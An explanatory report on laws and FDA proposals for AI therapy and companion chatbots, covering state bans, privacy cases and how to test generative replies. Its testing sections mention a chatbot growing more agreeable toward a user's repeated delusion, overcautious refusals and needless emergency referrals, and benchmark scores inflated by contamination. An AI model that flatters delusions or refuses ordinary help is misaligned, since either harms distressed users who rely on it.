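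Five more states passed laws in 2026, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026): Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Some of these laws contain exceptions that Illinois's law lacks. The Vermont General Assembly's *No. 156* (2026) allows approved studies, as well as FDA-authorized products that a clinician prescribes or recommends. Maine exempts research and tools authorized by federal health agencies, according to the law firm Orrick. Rhode Island's law follows the Illinois model. It starts on January 1, 2027, according to Becker's, but on June 22, 2026, according to Moen's *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (2026), a table published by an app maker.

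The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026) restricts how therapists use AI, and lets AI take part in a therapeutic conversation only if the therapist is taking part at the same time. It also forbids anyone to suggest that an AI system provides psychotherapy, or that its users' data has protection comparable to therapist-client confidentiality. A company can still sell a supportive chatbot that makes neither claim, so the law is narrower than the ban on AI therapy chatbots that Becker's describes. The law exempts some products that have gone through the FDA, but only if they do "not diagnose or treat mental health disorders". Read literally, this condition excludes the products that the FDA reviews most closely.

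The table compares the main laws, including Utah's, which permits chatbots under conditions.

| State | Who can be penalized | Penalty | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Anyone offering therapy without a licensed professional, and professionals who delegate too much to AI | Up to $10,000 per violation | Self-help materials, peer support, religious counseling |
| Nevada | AI companies, and people who pose as therapists; licensing boards discipline clinicians | Up to $15,000 per violation | Self-help products, administrative tools |
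| Utah | Companies that supply mental health chatbots | Up to $2,500 per violation | Scripted content, tools that only connect people with a therapist |
| Tennessee | Anyone who presents AI as a qualified mental health professional | $5,000 per violation | None needed, since the law covers only claims |
| Vermont | Companies; licensing boards discipline clinicians | Consumer protection remedies, including private lawsuits | Approved research, FDA-authorized products used through a clinician |
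| Colorado | Therapists, and anyone making a banned claim | Professional discipline, or consumer protection law | Approved research, and wellness tools that carry a disclaimer |

The Illinois act does not define a violation, so the size of a fine depends heavily on how officials count them. If the state counted each of 1,000 users as a separate violation, the maximum would be $10 million, but if it counted the product as a single violation, the maximum would be $10,000.

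### Utah's conditions

The Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) applies to generative chatbots that hold therapy-like conversations, if the supplier says they can help with a mental health condition or a reasonable person would think so even without that claim. The chatbot must disclose that it is AI before the first use, again after a week's absence and whenever a user asks. Suppliers may not sell users' messages or health information, or use the messages to choose advertisements. They may share health information with contractors who help run the chatbot, but both must then follow HIPAA's rules.

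According to Counsel Stack's *Utah § 58-60-118*, a supplier also has a legal defense against charges of practicing without a license if it meets certain conditions. It must file a written safety policy with the state, follow it, involve licensed therapists in development, and keep records of the foundation models and training data. It must also test the chatbot before release and regularly afterward to ensure that its output poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist.

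That standard is hard to meet because no randomized trial has compared a course of treatment with a generative chatbot to one with a therapist. The statute requires a policy describing the testing but does not require the state to approve the results. The defense does not protect a supplier from other lawsuits, such as one over a death.

### The case for and against bans

In Illinois House Democrats' *Rep. Barbara Hernandez Backs AI Healthcare Reform Bill* (2025), Hernandez compares a therapy chatbot to someone who diagnoses stomach pain while pretending to have medical training. Patients often cannot judge whether treatment is good, so licensing gives them a provider who has met a minimum standard and must answer for mistakes. The stated purpose of Vermont's act is more urgent: to protect people from psychological harm, "including death by suicide".

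Opponents of state bans point to patients who have no therapist. The Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that Nevada could prematurely deny its residents a safe and effective treatment. Karin Andrea Stephan, who runs the company behind the mental health chatbot Earkick, told Newsday that millions of people already use these tools and won't go back.

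Reason's description goes beyond the evidence, since Limbic's chatbot did no better than a workbook and the main trials excluded people at risk of suicide. But the bans miss most of the use they are meant to address. Someone in Illinois can still discuss a panic attack with ChatGPT, which its maker doesn't offer as therapy. The bans most clearly affect companies that build chatbots for treatment, hire clinicians and run trials, so they could push people from a monitored chatbot to an unmonitored one. Laws against false claims, like Tennessee's, avoid this problem but don't address bad replies from a chatbot that claims no qualifications.

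California's legislature passed a similar bill by 40–0 and 74–1, but the governor vetoed it on September 30, 2026 (LegiScan, *CA SB903*, 2026). Its sponsors included the state's associations of psychologists and of marriage and family therapists (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, *Bill Analysis*, 2026). Therapists know the dangers of bad treatment well, but they also have a professional interest in limiting the practice of therapy to licensed people.

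### Laws on companion chatbots

Other laws cover chatbots that act as friends or partners, whether or not anyone calls them therapy. These laws better match how most people use chatbots for support.

New York's AI companion law has been in force since November 5, 2025. According to Lopopolo, operators must detect signs of self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. They must also remind users at the start of each session, and every three hours, that they are not talking to a person. The attorney general can seek $15,000 for each day of violation, and the money goes to a suicide prevention fund.

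California's SB 243, which regulates companion chatbots, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires protocols for responding to suicidal thoughts, reminders to minors that the chatbot is AI and that they should take a break, and measures to keep sexually explicit material from minors, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, so it could cover some general-purpose products.

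States enacted 14 more laws of this kind in the first half of 2026, eight in states fully controlled by Republicans and six in states fully controlled by Democrats, according to Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*. Most build on the California and New York laws. Republican-backed bills were more likely to include strong age checks and parental oversight. The *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists Washington's law as also covering sycophancy.

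Federal policy may have encouraged this focus. In December 2025 President Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws that were not "minimally burdensome". His order listed child safety among the subjects that federal action should leave to the states. Congress has not passed a chatbot law.

Reminding users every three hours that a chatbot is software may do little, since most already know it. The duty to detect danger matters more, but it depends on classifiers that miss some risky messages and raise false alarms. States have also mostly left compensation to existing law. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) found that, as of its publication, no state had passed a bill that year on liability for harm caused by AI tools. Families who sue over deaths therefore still rely mainly on product liability and negligence.

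### Rules in Europe and Britain

In the European Union, as in the United States, whether software counts as a medical device depends first on what its maker intends it to do. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, software meant to diagnose or treat an illness is a medical device, while software for well-being is not. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally falls into class IIa or higher, so an independent organization must check it before sale.

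The EU's AI Act adds rules that don't depend on a medical claim. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that manipulate people, or exploit weaknesses such as age or disability, in ways likely to cause significant harm. The maximum fine for breaking this ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Since August 2026, providers have had to make clear that a chatbot is AI unless this is obvious. The act also classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an independent check. Its maker must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. These device rules were originally due to start in August 2027, but a package that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 sets August 2028 as the latest date.

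In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) decides which software counts as a medical device. Under its 2025 guidance, the status of a digital mental health tool depends on its medical purpose and what the software does. Makers can certify their own devices in the lowest class. Limbic's referral chatbot, which does not use generative AI to write its replies, obtained the higher class IIa certification in 2023.

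The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) then advises the National Health Service on what to use. In 2023 it conditionally recommended several digital therapies for depression and anxiety while the service gathered more evidence. Patients use these structured programs with a practitioner's support. NICE included Beating the Blues despite its poor result in the REEACT trial.

### Germany pays for proof

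Germany has gone furthest in making apps part of ordinary care. Since 2020, doctors and psychotherapists have been able to prescribe apps from an official directory, and public health insurance, which covers nearly nine in ten Germans, pays for them. The Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices (BfArM) reviews each application for listing within three months. The app must already be certified as a medical device and meet security and data protection requirements, including a ban on using patients' data for advertising.

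The maker must also provide a comparative study showing that patients do better with the app than without it. If the evidence is promising but incomplete, BfArM can list the app provisionally for a year, or sometimes two, while the maker runs a trial. Insurers pay during this time, and BfArM removes apps that fail to show a benefit. The maker sets the price for the first year and then negotiates it with the insurers. This gives developers a routine way to get paid, which Pear Therapeutics lacked in the United States.

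Many of the listed apps treat mental health conditions. One, the depression program Deprexis, imitates a conversation by letting patients choose from prepared answers. A study can qualify by showing that an app is better than no app, which is easier than beating an active control. Therabot's trial against a waitlist had roughly this design. A generative chatbot would probably have more difficulty getting the device certificate, because its maker has to show that replies nobody has read in advance are safe.

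No generative chatbot appears to have entered the German directory or won a NICE recommendation as a treatment for a mental disorder. A European device certificate is harder to rule out because there is no complete public record of older certificates. Language models can be certified as medical devices in Europe for other uses. Prof. Valmed, a German tool that answers clinical questions from a checked set of documents, obtained a class IIb certificate in 2025, but its users are doctors, who can recognize and discard a bad answer.

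### What BetterHelp disclosed

Companies had mishandled mental health data before generative chatbots existed. BetterHelp sells telehealth with human therapists, and its sign-up questionnaire included questions about depression and suicidal thoughts. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, accused the company of promising to keep this information private while sharing data with Facebook, Snapchat and other advertising platforms. According to the FTC's complaint, BetterHelp uploaded the email addresses of more than seven million visitors and users to Facebook, which matched over four million of them to accounts.

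BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million without admitting wrongdoing, and the FTC barred it from sharing health data for advertising. The case was mainly about broken privacy promises, so a company that promised less would have been harder to punish. The therapists' own duty of confidentiality did not stop the company from using customer data for marketing.

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation covers health information whether or not the company handling it is a health provider. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, €5 million, partly for processing users' data without a valid legal basis.

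### What a full conversation adds

An email address reveals that someone looked for therapy, but a chat can also reveal the reasons, such as an affair, a crime or a plan to die, and details about relatives who never agreed to share them. Removing names gives limited protection. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which language models inferred personal attributes from ordinary text with up to 85% accuracy. If a company trains a model on the chats, the model may also memorize passages that others can extract.

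Users tend to underestimate this risk. In the earlier interviews by Kwesi and colleagues, people often took a chatbot's apparent empathy as a sign that it was accountable like a person. They also worried less about sharing emotional information than about sharing financial or location data.

For the newer study, researchers asked 354 American users how nine privacy controls would affect their willingness to confide in a chatbot. Controls for deleting chats increased willingness most, ahead of more technical options such as processing messages on the user's own device, though many doubted that deletion would remove everything. Requiring a second proof of identity made people feel better protected but less willing to use the chatbot, because it was one more obstacle when they were upset.

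In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and others, a federal judge ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted. The requirement to keep saving newly deleted chats ended that September. American courts generally cannot force a therapist to reveal what a patient said in treatment, but chats with ChatGPT have no equivalent protection.

### Character.AI's chats in bankruptcy

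Character.AI's bankruptcy, announced on October 12, 2026 and reported by Harrison Dupré for Futurism, raised the question of who may own such records when a company fails. US bankruptcy law treats customer data as property that a company can sell to pay its debts. If the company's privacy policy, which few users read, forbids the transfer, the company can sell the data only after the court appoints a privacy ombudsman and reviews and approves the sale.

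Forty-two state attorneys general objected to Character.AI's sale of user chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). The winning bid for the platform was more than $32 million. The company said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that user data would move to the buyer with the service, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

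Leaving minors' data out of the sale protects the group that many companion chatbot laws single out. If the court approves the sale, adults' conversations will go to a company the users did not choose, and some may describe other people's children or date from when the users were minors. Utah's ban on selling users' messages has no exception for bankruptcy, but it applies only to chatbots that a reasonable person would believe can help with a mental health condition. It might cover a user's chats with a character like Emilie, but probably not the same user's chats with a fictional friend.

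## What must be tested again when software writes its own replies?

Utah gives companies a legal defense if they test a mental health chatbot before release and regularly afterward, but it lets them choose the method. The method for testing apps is well established, but researchers are still working out one for generative chatbots, partly because the product a company sells can unintentionally differ from the one it tested.

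### Testing an app and testing a chatbot

When Click Therapeutics tested Motivista, its schizophrenia app, participants worked through 44 prewritten lessons. Patients who are prescribed the app can expect the same lessons, so the trial tested the treatment they receive, although it can't be used to predict how many will persist. A generative chatbot writes its replies during the conversation, so the treatment can differ at every step.

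| Step | App with fixed content | Generative chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the content | Clinicians can read every lesson | Clinicians can read only a sample of replies |
| Running the trial | Participants all get the same material | Each participant has a different conversation |
| Releasing the product | Patients get the version from the trial | Patients may get a newer model or less supervision |
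| Changing it later | Clinicians can review the part that changed | A small change can affect any reply |

Supervision can be part of what a trial measures. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), staff monitored Therabot's messages in near real time, so its trial tested the chatbot together with the people monitoring it. Golden and Aboujaoude point out that this limits what the trial can show about the chatbot working alone.

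After release, a developer may change the chatbot's instructions, reference documents or filters, and the foundation model's supplier may replace the model. A developer can negotiate a contract to keep one version of the model, or run an openly available model on its own computers, as the Dartmouth team could with Falcon and Llama 2. Either choice leaves the developer with an aging model, and a contract helps only while the supplier keeps the old version running.

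### Why old conversations cannot be replayed

Engineers often check a software update by running old inputs through the new version and comparing the results, but with a chatbot this works only for the first message.

Suppose a trial participant wrote "I failed again, what's the point", and the chatbot asked whether they meant their driving test or life in general. The participant answered, "Everything, really." After a model update, the chatbot replies to the same first message with three tips for passing the test. The participant's recorded answer no longer fits, and no one knows what they would have written instead. They might have thanked the chatbot and left without mentioning that they felt hopeless.

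A developer could give the new model the first ten messages of the old conversation and grade only its next reply. This check is useful, but the old model wrote half of those messages. If the new model would have taken the conversation in a different direction by the third message, its users may rarely reach the situation being tested. The check also misses problems that build up gradually, such as a chatbot that agrees slightly more each time a user repeats a delusion.

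Even a single message needs many tests, because the reply varies. If a model gives a dangerous reply to a certain message 2% of the time, one test has a 98% chance of missing the problem, and 50 tests still have a 36% chance. A developer would need about 150 tests of that message for a 95% chance of seeing the dangerous reply at least once. In 2024, FDA advisers discussing generative AI in all kinds of medical devices suggested that companies report how repeatable their results are and how often the software makes things up, according to the FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025).

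### How much testing researchers have done

Hua, Siddals and colleagues (2025) reviewed 160 studies of mental health chatbots from 2020 to 2024 in *Charting the evolution of artificial intelligence mental health chatbots from rule-based systems to large language models* (World Psychiatry). They sorted the studies into three stages: laboratory tests of the software, pilots that check whether people will use it, and trials of whether it reduces symptoms. Forty-seven percent of all the studies tested clinical efficacy. Among studies of chatbots built on large language models, only 16% did, and 77% were still at the laboratory stage.

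Scripted chatbots had years to accumulate trials, while language models appeared in 45% of the new studies in 2024, so some of the gap in trials reflects how new language models are. The review also ends before the Therabot trial. But the evidence was not much stronger in the 2026 review by Leung and colleagues, where only seven of 66 studies tested a model in live use.

Researchers have also proposed many ways to evaluate these products. Golden and Aboujaoude compared seven, including one of their own. Most cover safety and the quality of replies, but none sets out how to track harm systematically after release. There is no report that people with experience of mental illness helped write the criteria for any of the seven. Any trial or validation of a method was done by its own creators, in two cases on their own chatbots.

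### Simulated patients and safety benchmarks

Testing for rare failures takes many conversations. To be 95% confident that fewer than one conversation in 10,000 goes dangerously wrong, a developer would need about 30,000 test conversations with no such failure. If a clinician took five minutes to read each one, this would take 2,500 hours, about as long as a full-time therapist spends in sessions over two years. The developer would have to repeat the test after the next update.

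Simulated patients, played by a language model, reduce part of the cost of testing. They can respond to whatever the chatbot says, which a recorded conversation cannot do. Developers can also simulate as many crises as they need without putting anyone in danger. At the 2025 hearing, Leo Celi and a colleague from MIT, Hilel, proposed that the FDA require companies to provide an interface through which outside researchers and clinicians could run such tests. Hilel said simulated patients also avoid using real patients' data.

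Simulated patients may not behave like real ones, and Google DeepMind's simulations of psychiatric interviews exaggerated a model's advantage. Simulated patients also can't get better, so testing a chatbot on them shows how it behaves, but not whether it treats depression.

A safety benchmark combines test conversations with a scoring guide so that different chatbots can be tested in the same way. In 2025, Spring Health, which has developed its own chatbot, introduced a benchmark for suicide risk called VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health). One language model simulates users who differ in their level of risk and how openly they discuss it. Another scores the chatbot's replies using a guide written by clinicians, which includes whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it and directed the user to human help.

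Public benchmarks can become less useful over time. If the test conversations end up in a foundation model's training data, the model may do well on the test without being any safer. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA calls this contamination and warns that scores can also bunch near the maximum and that test cases may not represent real patients.

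### Can AI grade the conversations?

To check VERA-MH's scoring, Spring Health's researchers asked licensed clinicians to rate the same simulated conversations as the AI rater. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between the AI rater and the clinicians' consensus. By this measure, the AI rater applied the scoring guide about as well as another clinician would, at least in simulated conversations about one subject.

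Other AI raters have done worse. Lyu and colleagues cite research in which language models tended to overrate replies and missed many safety concerns that mental health professionals had identified. In their own study, they gave an AI rater the same clinical rules that their filter applied step by step, and the two reached the same final outcome in only 35.4% of 294 conversations. The rater gave identical verdicts in three repeated runs even though it misapplied the rules about crisis resources, so consistent ratings aren't necessarily correct.

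Human judgment is not a fixed standard either. The two clinicians in that study, both doctoral trainees, independently rated the severity of 94 messages. They agreed exactly on 59 and were no more than one level apart on 89. If two clinicians disagree about whether a message shows moderate or high distress, no one can be certain whether an AI rater got it right.

A developer can still use an AI rater to read every conversation and have clinicians check a sample that includes conversations the rater passed. If clinicians checked only the flagged conversations, they would find the rater's false alarms but not the dangers it missed.

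### Watching a chatbot after release

Postmarket monitoring, which takes place after release, uses conversations with real patients and can reveal problems that nobody thought to simulate. The FDA has discussed repeating the original benchmark at intervals, asking independent clinicians to review samples of conversations, and looking for drift, a gradual decline in performance.

Reviewing random samples is a poor way to find rare dangers. Suppose an update raises the rate of dangerous conversations from one in 10,000 to three in 10,000. Clinicians who read 1,000 random conversations a month would find an average of 0.1 dangerous ones before the update and 0.3 after it, so in most months they would find none either way. In a service with a million conversations a month, the same update would cause 200 more dangerous ones. Reviewers therefore have to concentrate on conversations that software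 flags as risky, and they will miss dangerous ones that it doesn't flag.

Without a comparison group, falling symptom scores after release are weak evidence of benefit. A company could learn more by randomly giving some users the updated version and others the old one for several weeks, then comparing their symptoms. It would need hundreds of people in each group to detect a small difference.

The questionnaire must also stay the same. Researchers validated the PHQ-9 with fixed wording and order. If a chatbot rephrases the questions or works them into a conversation, people may understand them differently. Golden and Aboujaoude argue that scores collected this way are provisional until studies show that they match scores from the standard form. An update could change how the chatbot asks about sleep, and the company might mistake the resulting change in scores for a change in its users' health.

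### What the FDA's advisers asked for

In November 2025 the FDA asked its advisers to consider a hypothetical product, a prescription chatbot built on a large language model that imitates a conversation with a therapist. In the scenario, a clinician prescribes it to a patient with major depression who is often tearful because of growing stress. The patient has repeatedly refused therapy but is willing to try software, and uses the chatbot alone at home.

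The agency then changed the product several times, for example by removing the prescription. The table gives the advisers' main requests, as the FDA summarized them.

| Version of the product | What the advisers wanted |
|---|---|
| Prescribed to adults with diagnosed depression | Stronger comparisons than a waitlist, few exclusions, outcomes beyond the PHQ-9, and a count of missed safety events |
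| Sold without a prescription to people already diagnosed | Mild depression only, evidence as strong as for supervised use, and proof of the diagnosis |
| Sold without a prescription to diagnose and treat depression | Close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses, extensive randomized trials, and a way to stop or bring in a person when unsure |
| The same, for several conditions related to sadness | A very high standard of evidence, including long-term research |
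| Prescribed to people aged 21 or younger | Large trials in that age group, limits on use, and continuous oversight by clinicians |

The advisers were strongly uncomfortable with any future version that young people could use without a prescription. Even for adults, they wanted testing to begin under clinicians' oversight and proceed in steps. They also wanted companies to watch for excessive use after release.

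Published trials fall well short of the standard in the first row. Therabot's trial compared it with a waitlist, and the studies of Ash and Limbic Care excluded people at risk of suicide. Trial participants have also usually volunteered for some kind of help, unlike the patient in the FDA's example, who has refused therapy.

Counting missed safety events also takes large trials. If a chatbot responded properly to all 100 crises in a trial, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%. In the study of Ash, software flagged about one session in 100 as a possible crisis, so a trial with similar patients would need about 10,000 sessions to observe 100 crises.

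Choosing a comparison is also difficult. The FDA describes controls that match the device in everything except the treatment, including how long people spend using it. For a therapy chatbot, that might be a chatbot that chats pleasantly but offers no therapy. In Kuta and colleagues' small trial, however, ordinary ChatGPT did about as well as a purpose-built chatbot, so pleasant conversation may itself be a treatment. A trial might then find no difference between two tools that both helped.

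### Grading a chatbot like a doctor

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with 26 questions for the public. It covers generative AI in every branch of medicine. The agency stresses that the paper is not guidance, changes no policy and leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers to carry out the ideas in it.

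The paper begins by judging risk along two axes. One is how independently the software acts, from giving general information, to steering the user toward an action, to acting with or without a clinician's supervision. The other is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong answer. By this measure, explaining how sleep affects mood would be low-risk, while advising a suicidal person to stay home and rest would be high-risk, even though the chatbot only writes text.

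According to the law firm Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the FDA recognizes that a conversation can move between these levels, shifting from information toward instructions. An instruction may still count as one even if the software adds "talk to your doctor." The agency would also count errors of too much caution as well as too little, since sending everyone to the emergency room causes harm too. Unlike the wellness policy, this approach is based mainly on what the software does. But it applies only to medical devices, so it would not cover ChatGPT.

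The FDA is considering what it calls a competency-based approach to deciding whether a device is ready for patients, loosely modeled on how medicine trains and licenses doctors. A company can't test a chatbot on every message, just as an examiner can't test a doctor on every case they might meet. The company would start with benchmarking, or laboratory tests of the finished product. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* quotes the agency's description of this approach.

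Innolitics lists ten areas the tests could cover. Several suit a therapy chatbot, such as how quickly it recognizes an emergency, whether it stays within its purpose when a user tries to manipulate it emotionally, and whether the quality of its replies declines over a long conversation. Refusing too often would also count as a failure. Companies would set the passing score in advance, and graders, including any language model used as a grader, would have to be independent of both the device maker and the foundation model's developer.

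The second step is clinical confirmation, which checks the device under real or realistic conditions. The FDA describes five methods and does not expect every device to need a trial with patients. The table shows how the methods apply to a chatbot for depression.

| Method | How it might work for a therapy chatbot | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The chatbot replies to messages from past patients | The patients were writing to someone else |
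| Shadow deployment | It drafts replies during real text therapy, but patients see only the therapist's | Patients never react to the chatbot |
| Standardized patients | Trained actors talk to it | Actors may be easier to interview and cannot recover |
| Clinician adjudication | Experts judge its handling of real cases | A good session may not relieve symptoms |
| Prospective study | Patients use it and researchers measure the results | Takes the most time and money |

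The first two methods would work well for software that reads a scan, because the scan stays the same whatever the software concludes. They suit therapy poorly because what a patient says next depends on the software's reply, which is also why developers cannot replay old conversations.

Comparing the device with a competent clinician raises a similar problem. The FDA suggests that a panel's consensus or a typical clinician could set the standard. Limbic's software outscored therapists in single sessions but did no better than a workbook at reducing symptoms. In medicine, exams test the doctor, and separate trials test the drugs the doctor prescribes. A therapy chatbot is both the clinician and the treatment, so a competency test could replace only the exams.

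### Model files and a trade between early and late evidence

Many device makers build on another company's foundation model and know little about how that company trained it. The FDA proposes letting model developers give the agency a confidential file on the training data, known failures, safeguards and plans for updates. With permission, a device maker could then refer to the file in its own application. The file would not count as approval of the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to prove that its own product was safe and effective.

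This might help a small company whose supplier won't share details with it. But the file would be voluntary, and the FDA recognizes that model developers have little incentive to disclose such information.

The FDA suggests using the original tests as a baseline and repeating them after an update. It already lets companies describe planned changes in advance and make them later without a new application. Hall Render notes that this works best when a company can specify the change. Few developers could specify how a future foundation model will reply to someone in distress.

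The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release if a company does more monitoring afterward. Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to device makers and says it proposed this approach in 2024, considers it the most important idea in the paper. Innolitics argues that a trial tests one version of a model at one time and can bankrupt a company before it has any revenue, while monitoring continues for as long as people use the product.

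That argument is convincing for drift and unexpected failures. It is weaker for efficacy, which is easiest to measure against a comparison group before everyone can get the product. If a rare failure leads to a suicide, monitoring will detect the failure only after the death.

### Objections from industry, clinicians and consumer groups

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the two axes in principle in its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but says that companies and reviewers have no consistent way to place a device on them. It worries that a small difference in classification could bring much heavier requirements, leading companies to design products around the boundary. The Chamber also objects to the word "competency" because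 it implies a general, humanlike ability, and prefers tests of specific tasks, such as gathering information or recognizing when a patient needs urgent help.

The Chamber also asks the FDA not to treat a tool as riskier just because patients use it directly. It contrasts a tool that collects information for a later appointment with a riskier one that tells someone to change their medication now. The request is reasonable for many devices, but a therapy chatbot influences its user during the conversation, when there may be no clinician to check its replies.

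Adrienne Lenz, a device regulation specialist, writes in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) that the proposed benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially the testing that device makers already do under other names. She thinks a more basic problem is that the FDA does not explain how a company should decide what counts as passing when the product's replies vary. She also doubts the trade between early and late evidence, because an older FDA document allowed something similar and the agency has been reluctant to use it.

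Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing health care providers want technology companies to be accountable for the safety and performance of their tools, arguing that the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. At the 2025 hearing, Andrew Trister of the health technology company Verily said that liability usually falls on whoever deploys the software, because technology companies have nothing like a malpractice system. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work. A federal test of clinical competence could also conflict with state bans like the one in Illinois.

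At the 2025 hearing, consumer groups had already opposed lighter testing before release. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen said the FDA too often approves products first and looks for problems later, and he wanted companies to analyze drift before approval. He also said children should not use autonomous AI therapy until trials had proved it safe and effective in adults. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research wanted randomized trials and opposed letting such tools use the shorter 510(k) process. She doubted that an understaffed agency could keep track of products that change constantly.

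Other speakers suggested ways around the staffing problem. Jacobson proposed that developers do the continuous testing and the FDA audit how they do it. Miguel Amador of Complear Health wanted independent organizations to share the work, which would address the conflict of interest when a company tests its own product.

Companies may wait a long time for firm rules. The law firm Covington notes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 but took years to issue the main guidance, and that policy emerged in the meantime from decisions on individual products. The evidence the FDA accepts for the first therapy chatbot could therefore become the standard for later ones before the agency writes any general rule.
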